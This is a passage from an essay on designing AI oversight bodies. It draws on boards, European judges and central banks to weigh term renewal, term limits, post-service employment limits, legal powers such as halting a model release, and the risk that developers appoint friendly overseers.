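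Both sides measure the value of a company to its shareholders, which is the wrong outcome for an AI overseer. If a safety committee delays a profitable model for good reasons, the share price may fall. Cremers and colleagues make a more useful argument, that a board which shareholders cannot replace overnight can make long-term promises that employees and business partners will believe. By the same reasoning, a whistleblower might be more willing to trust an overseer if most of its members will still be there next year.

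### What carries over to AI overseers

The finding on renewal applies best to AI oversight, because experts who want another term have the same incentive as judges to please whoever can reappoint them. The Commission can renew the two-year terms of the EU's scientific panel without limit, so its members face the same incentive as Strasbourg judges did before 2010, and face it more often. The finding applies less directly to Anthropic's trustees, because their colleagues renew their one-year terms, while the Strasbourg judges depended on the governments they were judging.

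A single long term is harder to offer when the work is part-time and badly paid. Strasbourg judges and central bank governors have full-time salaries, and a nine-year term can be the main job of a career. A professor who spends a few days a month on a panel will probably leave before her term ends if she gets a better offer. A judge's possible next employer is usually a government with dozens of cases before the court, while an AI expert's may be the one company she oversees. A single term therefore works best alongside a limit on later employment.

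Strict time limits can be harmful when independent experts are scarce. Large companies can recruit new directors from thousands of experienced managers, but an AI overseer has far fewer qualified candidates without ties to a developer and may struggle to replace a good member. But expertise in AI dates so quickly that another year of service may stop helping well before the ninth, though nobody has measured when. The nine-year limit at Meta's Oversight Board is a reasonable guess for people who judge posts, but it is little help in setting a limit for people who test models.

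Legal force makes the biggest difference, because a central bank governor with secure tenure can raise interest rates against the government's wishes, while many AI overseers can only advise. Even among central banks, a legal limit on lending to the government predicted inflation better than the rules about the governor did. The equivalent for an AI overseer would be the power to halt a release or an enforceable right to see a model before release. A designer who has to choose should probably bargain for one of those before longer terms.

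The seesaw effect is the main reason to be careful with strong protections against removal. A developer that can't dismiss an overseer, or refuse her another term, has more reason to choose a friendly one. Central bank appointments were less political when an outside institution was watching and the government wanted something from that institution. A developer is in a similar position when it needs a licence, a government contract or a state's consent to a restructuring, and that is a good time for outsiders to insist on a say in who is appointed.
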